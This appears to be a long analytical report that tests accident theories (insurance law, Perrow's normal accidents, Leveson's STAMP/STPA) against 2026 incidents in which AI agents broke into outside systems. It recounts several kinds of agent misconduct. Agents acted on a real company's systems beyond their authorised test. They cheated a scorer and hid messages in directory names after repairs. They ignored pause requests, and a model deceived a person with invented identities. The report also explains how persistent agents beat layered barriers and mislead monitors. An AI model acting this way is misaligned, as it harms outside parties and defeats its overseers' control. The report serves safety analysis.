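The viewpoint rule determines who pays, but it doesn't explain what caused the harm. Demoliere's crash was an accident under one policy and not under the other, though its causes were the same. An engineer who wanted to protect pedestrians from drivers like Popadich would consider the same barriers whichever insurer had to pay.

Insurance can also distort records of what caused a harm. Delgado dropped his claim of deliberate assault and then agreed with Reid that the beating was a negligent mistake, which the insurer was more likely to have to pay for. The trial court called their settlement "contrived". Victims of an AI break-in would have a similar reason to accuse a developer of negligence rather than something worse. Researchers who build incident databases from lawsuits should therefore be wary of copying the plaintiff's description of anyone's state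 of mind.

Engineers can usefully borrow the practice of naming the party for whom an event is an accident. A murder can be an accident for the landlord but not for the murderer. Likewise, a break-in that OpenAI's agents intended and OpenAI didn't can be an accident only for OpenAI. Even someone who denies that agents have intentions can agree that OpenAI didn't intend the break-in.

A standard could adopt the operator's viewpoint by adding a few words, such as "unintended by the operator", which the IAEA's glossary already uses in its entry for "event". Court cases suggest that the committee should also specify whether an employee's or an AI system's intentions can ever count as the operator's. In *RJC Realty*, the court had to decide this about an employee even though the policy already contained the words "from the standpoint of the insured".

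Choosing whose viewpoint counts is harder in safety engineering than in insurance. An insurance contract names the insured, but nothing comparable names the party whose intentions matter when one company's model, running inside another company's product, harms a third. The courts' reason for using the insured's viewpoint doesn't apply to safety engineering either. Courts read the contract as the insurer and the insured would expect, and insurers mainly worry about policyholders who cause harm on purpose. Engineers worry instead about an opponent that searches for weaknesses, and naming a party in the definition doesn't reduce that threat.

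## Can normal accident theory explain harm by an AI system that is working toward a goal?

The best-known general theory of why accidents happen comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some are unavoidable because of how a system's parts interact. Perrow was writing after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that some AI security experts had thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI." In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applied Perrow's theory to the attack on Hugging Face in a commentary titled *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*.

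### Complexity and coupling

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Engineers know this, so they add alarms, buffers and back-ups. But in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that two or more failures, perhaps small ones, can interact in a way no designer anticipated and get past all of these safeguards.

Two properties make this more likely. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in unfamiliar or hidden ways. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others and there is little slack, such as a way to pause the process or switch to another method. Perrow placed industries and organisations on a grid with these two properties as its axes.

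| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: engineers understand the failure but may be unable to stop it | Nuclear plant: failures combine in unexpected ways and spread quickly |
| Loose coupling | Post office: staff can see a problem and work around it | University: surprises are common, but a substitute can teach the class |

Perrow distinguishes component-failure accidents, in which failures follow an anticipated sequence, from system accidents, or normal accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He calls system accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them inescapable, though they can still be rare. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, reports that the nuclear industry filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of them described accidents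 and that perhaps 5% to 10% of those accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred within 13 seconds. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but they pushed against valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and then stuck. The fourth failure was in the control panel, where a light showed that the signal to close the relief valve had been sent, and the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

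The plant lost about a third of its coolant over the next 140 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators cut back the emergency water, as their training required, because another instrument indicated the system was about to overfill. More than half of the core melted. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow didn't think the company had tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he believed one would eventually have happened even if it had. He writes that in the purest kind of system accident, "no one did anything seriously wrong".

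### What the theory assumes about intent

According to *Book Review*, Perrow defines an accident as an unintended and unfortunate event that damages people or objects and disrupts more than a single unit of the system. Like most of the engineering standards, the definition doesn't specify who must not have intended the event. The omission hardly matters for a nuclear plant, because nobody on the staff wants a meltdown. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI and say explicitly that analysts should generally assume that the people who run a system are acting in good faith to avoid failure.

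The theory can nevertheless cover some deliberate acts. Scott Snook used it to explain how two American fighter jets shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials, and Perrow praises his analysis. The pilots fired on purpose, after challenging the helicopters by radio and flying past to look at them. But many small mistakes, faulty assumptions and mismatches between organisations had misled them about what they were shooting at.

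Claude Opus 4.7 was in a similar position when it attacked a real company that it mistook for a willing participant. So normal accident theory can probably explain harm that an AI system pursues because it is mistaken about its situation. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain this way, since some of the agents involved wrote that it was out of scope.

### Objections to Perrow

Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign some technologies, because adding safety devices also adds complexity. For example, engineers installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

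Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow's view too pessimistic. They accept that redundancy can backfire but object that Perrow considers no other engineering solution. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or separate its parts. They don't have to predict every cause of an accident either, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing what might sink it. Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can happen when every component is working. Leveson develops this point in her own theory, which treats accidents as failures of control. The point applies well to an agent that does what its training rewarded.

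On another question, Dulac and colleagues defend Perrow against researchers who argued that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have very few accidents, thanks to good training and a strong safety culture. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep planes far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. If loose coupling explains the good record of these systems, that record supports Perrow's theory. Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory and the rival one on accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and according to Perrow, the rival theory did worse.

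Another objection is that no evidence could refute the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a plant's clean record never rules out a future normal accident, and that an analyst may be able to decide whether an event counts as a normal accident by changing the definition of "the system". In practice, Perrow applied the label sparingly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he excluded Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl because he attributed them to serious management failures. His exclusions give us a reasonably strict standard to apply to OpenAI.

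### Normal accidents and AI

Researchers were applying Perrow's theory to AI by 2018. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must work together as a high-reliability organisation. The same year, Matthijs Maas argued that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is complex, opaque and fast, and because its designers have competing objectives and are racing each other. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which summarises his argument, suggests making AI easier to interpret, limiting its role in important social functions, and restricting its autonomy or speed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that operators find a system harder to understand as AI components do more of the work.

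In these accounts, AI is dangerous largely because it is fast and hard to understand, whether or not it is pursuing a goal. Of the remedies, restricting autonomy best suits an agent with a goal, but Maas's argument for it would apply equally to a malfunctioning trading program.

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating disasters as unforeseeable freak events. In the disasters they examined, people knew about the risks beforehand but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary argues that society can choose to tolerate some normal accidents, because redesigning a whole technology may cost more and "cheap" accidents teach useful lessons. Its main example is the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program meant to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, it disabled about 6,000 computers.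 Administrators and researchers improvised a defence, and the first organisation for coordinating responses to computer emergencies soon followed.

The worm is an imperfect comparison because it had a fixed set of ways to get into a computer and couldn't invent new ones once administrators had closed those.

### What the theory explains about Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several conditions like those Perrow describes. The agents all used the same package server, which could reach the internet to download software. Perrow calls this kind of link a common-mode connection, because one problem there affects many parts at once. The agents could use the server both to leave each other messages and to get out to the internet.

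The test gave the agents a motive to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that developers should stop using the test, because an agent with an impossible task expects a score of zero and has nothing to lose by cheating. Hugging Face users had also left login credentials exposed online. None of these conditions alone would have caused a break-in.

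OpenAI's staff also resembled the operators at Three Mile Island in some ways. When the agents' activity crashed the package server on 4 July, the company opened a security incident, blocked one route to higher privileges and rebuilt the server. The people in charge of this response didn't know that many agents had been using the server to cooperate. They didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using one in late May. The test was also a safety measure, like the zirconium in the Fermi reactor, because OpenAI ran it to find out which safeguards its models needed.

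But the attack may not meet Perrow's standard for a normal accident. It unfolded over days, so there was time to intervene. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Given that and the warning in May, it is hard to argue that nobody did anything seriously wrong. In OpenAI's favour, the security researcher Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that this kind of testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' capability. On balance, I think the attack was an avoidable accident in a complex system, like Bhopal and Challenger.

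### What it leaves out

Normal accident theory explains why there was a path to Hugging Face, but not why the agents kept looking until they found it. The failures at Three Mile Island combined by chance, whereas OpenAI's agents responded to the company's repairs. By 8 July they had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their board, this time by hiding messages in directory names.

The difference also undermines one of Perrow's few reassuring arguments. After Bhopal, the US government calculated that 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years could have been as deadly. None became a catastrophe, because other necessary conditions were missing. To cause one, a gas cloud needs the right wind or a spark, and people nearby who have had no warning. Perrow concluded that it is hard to have a catastrophe. This is much less reassuring if something is searching for the missing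 conditions, as the agents did when they found the credentials and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software.

Suppose there are three independent barriers between an agent and the outside world, and each fails one time in a hundred. A random event gets through all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If an agent can try each barrier 100 times, it gets through a given barrier with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and through all three with probability 0.63³, or about 0.25.

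The agent makes at most 300 attempts and keeps its progress between them, so once it is through one barrier, it can start on the next. A random event would have to defeat all three barriers at once, and 300 such events would still have only about a 0.0003 chance of causing a breach. Persistence alone therefore doesn't explain the agent's higher chance of causing one.

| What the barriers face | Chance that something gets through all three |
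|---|---|
| One random event | 0.000001 |
| One random event, if a shared fault also disables every barrier one time in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 300 random events | 0.0003 |
| An agent with 100 tries at each barrier | 0.25 |
| An agent with 10 tries at each barrier | 0.0009 |
| An agent with 100 tries, if each failed try has a 2% chance of getting it stopped | 0.03 |

Perrow's theory explains the difference between the top two rows. Barriers that look independent may share a weakness, which can make an accident a thousand times more likely than the engineers calculated. Kroll and colleagues make a related criticism of organisations that multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. But an engineer who corrects for shared faults still won't get close to 0.25 without including the agent's search in the calculation.

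(These figures again assume independent attempts. If a barrier has no flaw, 100 attempts will achieve no more than one.)

The lower rows suggest remedies that wouldn't make sense against random faults. Cutting the agent's tries from 100 to 10 reduces the risk about as much as making every barrier ten times more reliable. A developer can reduce the number of tries by letting an agent report that a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely in such cases. Monitoring also helps, because each try is another chance to detect a persistent agent. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Developers can therefore partly control how hard an agent searches, a factor that Perrow's two properties don't capture.

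### The case that AI failures are a mess

All of this assumes that an AI agent pursues its goal fairly consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) present evidence that AI failures are often much less orderly. They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

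They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and "error-incoherence" is the variance as a share of the total. Suppose someone asks an agent three times to set a room to 20°C, and it chooses 20, 23 and 26. The average is 3 degrees too high, so the squared bias is 9. The variance is 6, so the total error is 15 and the error-incoherence is 6/15, or 0.4. If it had chosen 23 every time, the error-incoherence would be 0, as one would expect from a system that consistently pursues the wrong target.

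Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually giving them at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. They also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step.

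Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because hard questions take longer. Among answers to the same science question, the longer half were considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. In the imitation experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as expected from statistical theory. But Hägele and colleagues note that this is usually impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions and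 start again.

### How far July contradicts this

The attack on Hugging Face looks like strong evidence on the other side. Wijk and colleagues describe a research effort lasting several days, in which agents set "tripwires" to report how the automatic scorer worked, then recruited other agents to end their own runs and set off the tripwires. OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the attack. Hägele and colleagues' main result implies that these agents should have been among the least coherent.

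In other respects, the agents were disorganised, and OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. One recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The effort was also useless, because the agents were wrong about the scorer.

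A difference in the kinds of task involved explains part of the conflict. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded what the researchers wanted. They warn that bias could come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is badly specified. The July attack is such a case, because OpenAI's training had rewarded some agents for cheating. The message board may also have made the agents more coherent as a group than individually, because they could check and build on each other's work. Hägele and colleagues expect error correction in general to reduce incoherence, though they didn't test groups of agents.

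A more basic problem is that their measure compares separate runs, whereas an agent pursues a goal within a single run. Suppose a model carefully plans and carries out a break-in to an outside system in one run out of 100, and behaves well in the rest. If we score a break-in as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is 0.01. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.99. Under this measure, almost all of this harm would count as inconsistency, even though the model planned it.

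The British tests of Claude Mythos 5 show the same effect. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which would give an error-incoherence of 0.79 if we treat the runs as repeats of one task. Yet in the worst of those runs, it invented several identities to deceive one person.

So *The Hot Mess of AI* gives good reason to doubt that a model pursues one fixed aim in every run. It doesn't show that any particular break-in was an accident in the ordinary sense, and an inconsistent model can still be dangerous if a single success is enough to cause harm. Suppose only one run in 100 tries to break into an outside system, and each of those has the 0.25 chance of getting through three barriers. Each run then has a 0.0025 chance of ending in a break-in, but the chance of at least one break-in over 1,000 runs is about 0.92.

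## Can systems-theoretic safety models handle a component with its own goal?

Normal accident theory explains how failures combine, but an agent that keeps looking for a way out of a test hasn't necessarily failed at anything. Nancy Leveson's accident theory may suit such an agent better, because it doesn't require any part to break. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls becoming discouraged around 2000, when engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. She decided that the standard methods rested on an outdated assumption, that accidents happen because components fail. She proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as a replacement.

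### How STAMP explains an accident

STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers set limits that a system must stay within, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a certain value, and two aircraft must never come too close. Whatever enforces a constraint is called a controller, which can be a person, a program, a team of managers or a government regulator.

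A controller works in a loop. It sends commands, or control actions, to the process it controls and receives feedback from sensors or reports. It uses the feedback to update its process model, its picture of the process's current state, and then chooses the next command by a rule called the control algorithm. For a human controller, the process model is whatever they believe about the process, and the algorithm might be a checklist. Large systems have many such loops in layers, with regulators over companies, managers over operators and operators over machines. An accident happens when the loops fail to enforce a constraint, even if nothing in them is broken.

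Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* applies this to the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed wouldn't react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and gave off gas. An automatic system then shut off the exhaust to keep liquid out of it, as its designers intended, and this trapped the gas. The operators had no reading for how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat.

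No safety device failed before the reactor burst. The operators had an incorrect process model and lacked some of the feedback they needed, and a protective system worked as designed but at a very bad time.

Leveson, in *Safety-III*, denies that accidents have a root cause. She wants investigators to find out why the whole set of controls didn't prevent the loss. Her model, STAMP, still allows investigators to study motives, as METR does in its request for root-cause investigations of AI agents, as long as they don't stop there. Training is also a control loop, in which the developer is the controller, rewards are the control actions, and scores are the feedback. When OpenAI's grader gave a good score to an agent that had stolen a program instead of rebuilding it, the feedback was misleading, and training strengthened the habit. A goal that the developer didn't want can therefore result from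 poor control at an earlier stage.

### From losses to scenarios

Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for accidents of this kind before they happen. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. List the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. "Aircraft come too close" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". A further constraint states what must happen if they come too close anyway.
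2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down the page and feedback goes up.
3. Go through the commands and ask how each could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might have no effect.

The third step uses four standard questions, which can be illustrated with the command to apply an airliner's brakes. Not giving the command can be unsafe when the plane has just landed, and giving it can be unsafe when the plane is taking off and already going too fast to stop. The command can also come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or last for the wrong length of time, as when the brakes release before the plane has slowed down. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which discusses STPA for AI, breaks the description of an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller,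 the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard that could follow.

There is some evidence that STPA finds flaws other methods miss. Leveson reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant where a hydrogen fire had exposed a design flaw. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had examined it using HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the flaw. A separate STPA team, which didn't know about the fire, found it with less than half the people and time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson, who developed STAMP, says the process industry needs more such comparisons.

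### Stuxnet

Leveson uses Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, to show that the analysis changes little when somebody causes the harm on purpose. The loss was damage to the centrifuges. The hazard was that they could spin too fast, and the constraint was that they must never exceed a maximum speed. The unsafe control action was a command to speed up when they were already at the maximum. One possible scenario is that the controller gave this command because it had a false reading of the speed.

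Either a broken sensor or an attacker could produce a false reading, and Leveson suggests the same safeguards for both, such as a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge. The limiter works regardless of what information the controller has. The gauge provides a reading that doesn't come from the software, but it helps only if somebody looks at it.

In her view, intent changes only the fourth step of STPA, in which analysts also ask whether an adversary could fake, change, block or read each signal in the diagram.

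Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, developed the idea into a security method called STPA-Sec. Specialists in security and operations work with experts on the system itself. They start with the losses and ask what allows the system to enter a vulnerable state that an attacker could exploit, whereas security teams often start with threats, by asking who might attack and how. Starting with the losses is sensible because the analysts usually know much more about their own system than about its enemies. It also lets them do most of the analysis without deciding what the attacker wants, or whether the attacker is a person.

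### An analysis of an agent under test

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent's hacking skill on a group of practice machines. In this control structure, the agent is a controller, because it sends commands to computers. It is also a controlled process, because staff give it instructions, read records of its activity and can stop the test. A very short STPA might contain these entries:

| Part of the analysis | Entry |
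|---|---|
| Loss | People outside the company lose data or a service |
| Hazard | An agent under test is able to act on computers outside the test |
| Constraint | An agent under test must not be able to act on computers outside the test |
| Unsafe control action | The agent sends commands to an outside computer while it has a connection to one |

The analysts then ask why the agent might send such a command. Three scenarios cover most of what Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

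The agent may be misinformed. Its instructions describe a simulation with no internet access, but somebody has left a connection open, so it treats a real computer as part of the exercise. Or it may know that the computer belongs to a real company but wrongly assume that the company has agreed to take part. Or it may know that the computer is real and off limits and go ahead anyway because only the result affects its score.

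A misinformed agent and one that is mistaken about its authority both have faulty process models, meaning that the beliefs they use to make decisions are wrong. An agent that pursues success by any means may have an accurate process model, but its control algorithm, the rule it uses to choose actions, is faulty. STPA already covers both kinds of fault, so an agent's unwanted goal doesn't need a new category. The table shows which safeguards would help in each scenario.

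| Safeguard | Misinformed | Mistaken about its authority | Success at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection between the test machines and the outside | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Activity records that the agent can't alter | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A way to stop the test that doesn't need the agent's cooperation | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| True information about which computers are real | Helps | Little use | Unreliable |
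| A clear list of permitted targets | Usually helps | Helps | Unreliable |
| Training that gives no credit for results from forbidden methods | Little use | Little use | Helps |
| Checks for attempts to conceal activity | Little use | Little use | Helps |

The top three rows support Leveson's claim. A company that adopted those safeguards wouldn't need to know which scenario it was in. This is useful because the scenario can be hard to identify, and Anthropic revised its account of one attack within six weeks. Real agents also don't always fit a single column. Claude Mythos 5, for example, ignored strong evidence that its target was real but stopped when researchers stated this as a certainty.

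Intent matters in the bottom two rows, and an engineer who considered only honest mistakes would have no reason to include them. They also call for different expertise, because one changes how the developer trains its models and the other resembles the work of a fraud investigator.

### What analysts have found at AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) seems to be the first detailed analysis of this kind for the most advanced AI systems. It concerns a hypothetical agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and can read confidential code, though nobody knows whether to trust it. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation. Mylius focused on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and traced the possible causes of four unsafe control actions.

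Some of the causes were technical, such as a software bug combined with no check that a command had worked. Others involved people. Security staff might lack the authority to shut an agent down when research managers want its results, or might wrongly decide that closer monitoring is enough. Human reviewers might be easier to persuade than the designers assumed. Several of these causes would matter whatever the agent's goal, and an analyst who looks only at the model could easily miss them.

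Mylius avoids the word "accident" so that the analysis can cover deliberate misuse. But the glossary defines an incident as an "undesired, unacceptable, and unplanned event". Like Leveson's 1995 definition of an accident, this requires the event to be unplanned as well as undesired, which makes it hard to apply to an event that an agent planned.

Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in response to the objection companies may raise that STPA is slow and expensive. Two engineers working part-time for five months looked for threats to a service's reliability. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find the causes identified in the AI analysis, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

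A few months later, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offered a table of prompts for analysts of systems that contain AI. Several of the prompts concern an AI system with goals of its own. It might obey commands only when they don't interfere with those goals, or staff might believe it has the intended goal because their tests can't distinguish that goal from its actual one. Another prompt describes an AI system that refuses a command because it recognizes that obeying would create a hazard.

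The table covers AI systems in operation but not their training, so it can't be used to trace an unwanted goal back to the rewards that produced it. Solving alignment is outside the paper's scope, and the paper leaves open whether the method is useful for AI far more capable than people.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They combined STPA with STECA, a method for finding gaps in an organisation's published plans, and FRAM, a method for studying how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident.

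With STECA, they found that the documents mention four kinds of control without naming anyone to exercise them. One is the authority to pause or restrict a model. The documents do name someone who can expand a model's use, but nobody who can cut it back. (Companies may have such people and not say so.)

The STPA analysis includes ways a correct command can arrive too late. Staff might realize they need to stop an agent, but the decision has to pass through several people, or the warning waits in a queue. The public documents mention a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent that acts once every six seconds would take 300 actions.

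The FRAM analysis identified a different kind of risk. People under pressure to work faster may relax several safeguards at once, and each change can look reasonable by itself. A company may also replace a model overnight and leave its monitoring adjusted to the old one.

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's internal data, so they can't say whether these things happen in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity.

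None of the three studies tested its predictions as the fertiliser comparison did. The attack on Hugging Face would make a good test. Someone could give a team only the design information that OpenAI had in June 2026, ask for an STPA, and see whether the scenarios included agents cooperating through a shared server. (The hard part would be finding qualified engineers who hadn't heard about the attack.)

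### A component that reports on itself

All of this may underestimate how different an agent is from the parts that engineers usually analyse. A faulty valve has no information about the sensor that monitors it and doesn't change its behaviour if engineers move the sensor. An AI agent may have a good deal of information about its constraints. It may also have a model of the staff and be able to predict how they will react, and it writes much of the feedback that they use to judge it.

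An agent's explanations of its own work can weaken the feedback on which STAMP depends. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a human reviewer usually receives an agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. The reviewer then tends to check whether the code does what the explanation says, instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer can make this mistake, and the agent needn't be trying to deceive anyone. Something similar seems to have happened to Anthropic's automatic monitor, which flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning.

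Adding more monitors may not help much if they all rely on what the agent wrote, because the same misleading sentence can fool them all.

The other problem is that analysts write their scenarios in advance, and an agent can respond to the resulting safeguards. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company repaired the server. A faulty valve may stick again, but it doesn't search for another way to release the gas. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limit in FRAM, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best and excludes "deliberate optimisation against the controls".

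### How far the method can answer this

Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure in STPA "does not assume obedience". An arrow in the diagram means only that designers have provided a way to send a command or a report. The recipient may ignore the command, and the report may be false. Analysts are supposed to consider both possibilities, and they have had practice with people, who also know what their managers check and write many of the reports about their own work. For example, a shop that worries about theft doesn't rely on the cashier's account of what is in the till.

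The comparison with employees has limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands of people who together are far more capable than the executive. But it warns that AI may differ from people in its speed, how hard it optimises and the scale on which it could deceive.

Some constraints work even when the list of scenarios is incomplete. If test machines have no connection to the outside, analysts don't have to predict what an agent would do with one. A mechanical limiter would have held against Stuxnet whatever readings the attackers faked. Gaps in the list matter more for a safeguard that responds to one particular scenario, such as a filter that looks for a known method of attack.

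The agent that split a refund shows the same difference on a small scale. A limit on the total paid for each complaint would have applied however the agent divided the money, because it constrains the result instead of one way of reaching it. The limit isn't perfect, since an agent rewarded for closing complaints might find another way to make them look settled.

Analysts can also revise the list. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions an analysis depends on and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, one assumption was that the catalyst wouldn't react with ethylbenzene, and a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have given a warning. For an AI test, one assumption might be that agents can't communicate with each other. If OpenAI had written that assumption down and made someone responsible for it, the first sighting of the message board in May would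 have been a reason to stop and reassess.

These replies work best for an agent in a sealed test. Many agents are useful only because they have access to something valuable. A company can't disconnect a refund agent from the payment system or a coding agent from the code, so its staff have to rely more on monitoring, where an agent's influence over its own feedback does the most damage. STPA can identify every place where the staff depend on the agent's own reports, but it can't supply an independent source of information where none exists.

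STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by the probability that something fails. This avoids false precision, but it lists a misinformed agent alongside one that pursues success regardless of the consequences. A company with a limited budget needs to know that an agent persistently searching for a way past the barriers can be far more likely to breach them than a single random fault. Once STPA has shown which barriers matter, the company should have people or other AI systems try to get through them, as security teams already do.

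There might be no control structure that works for a sufficiently capable agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* argues that the analysis would still be useful, because it could show designers that they can't control the system and so shouldn't build it. Perrow reached a similar conclusion about some technologies.
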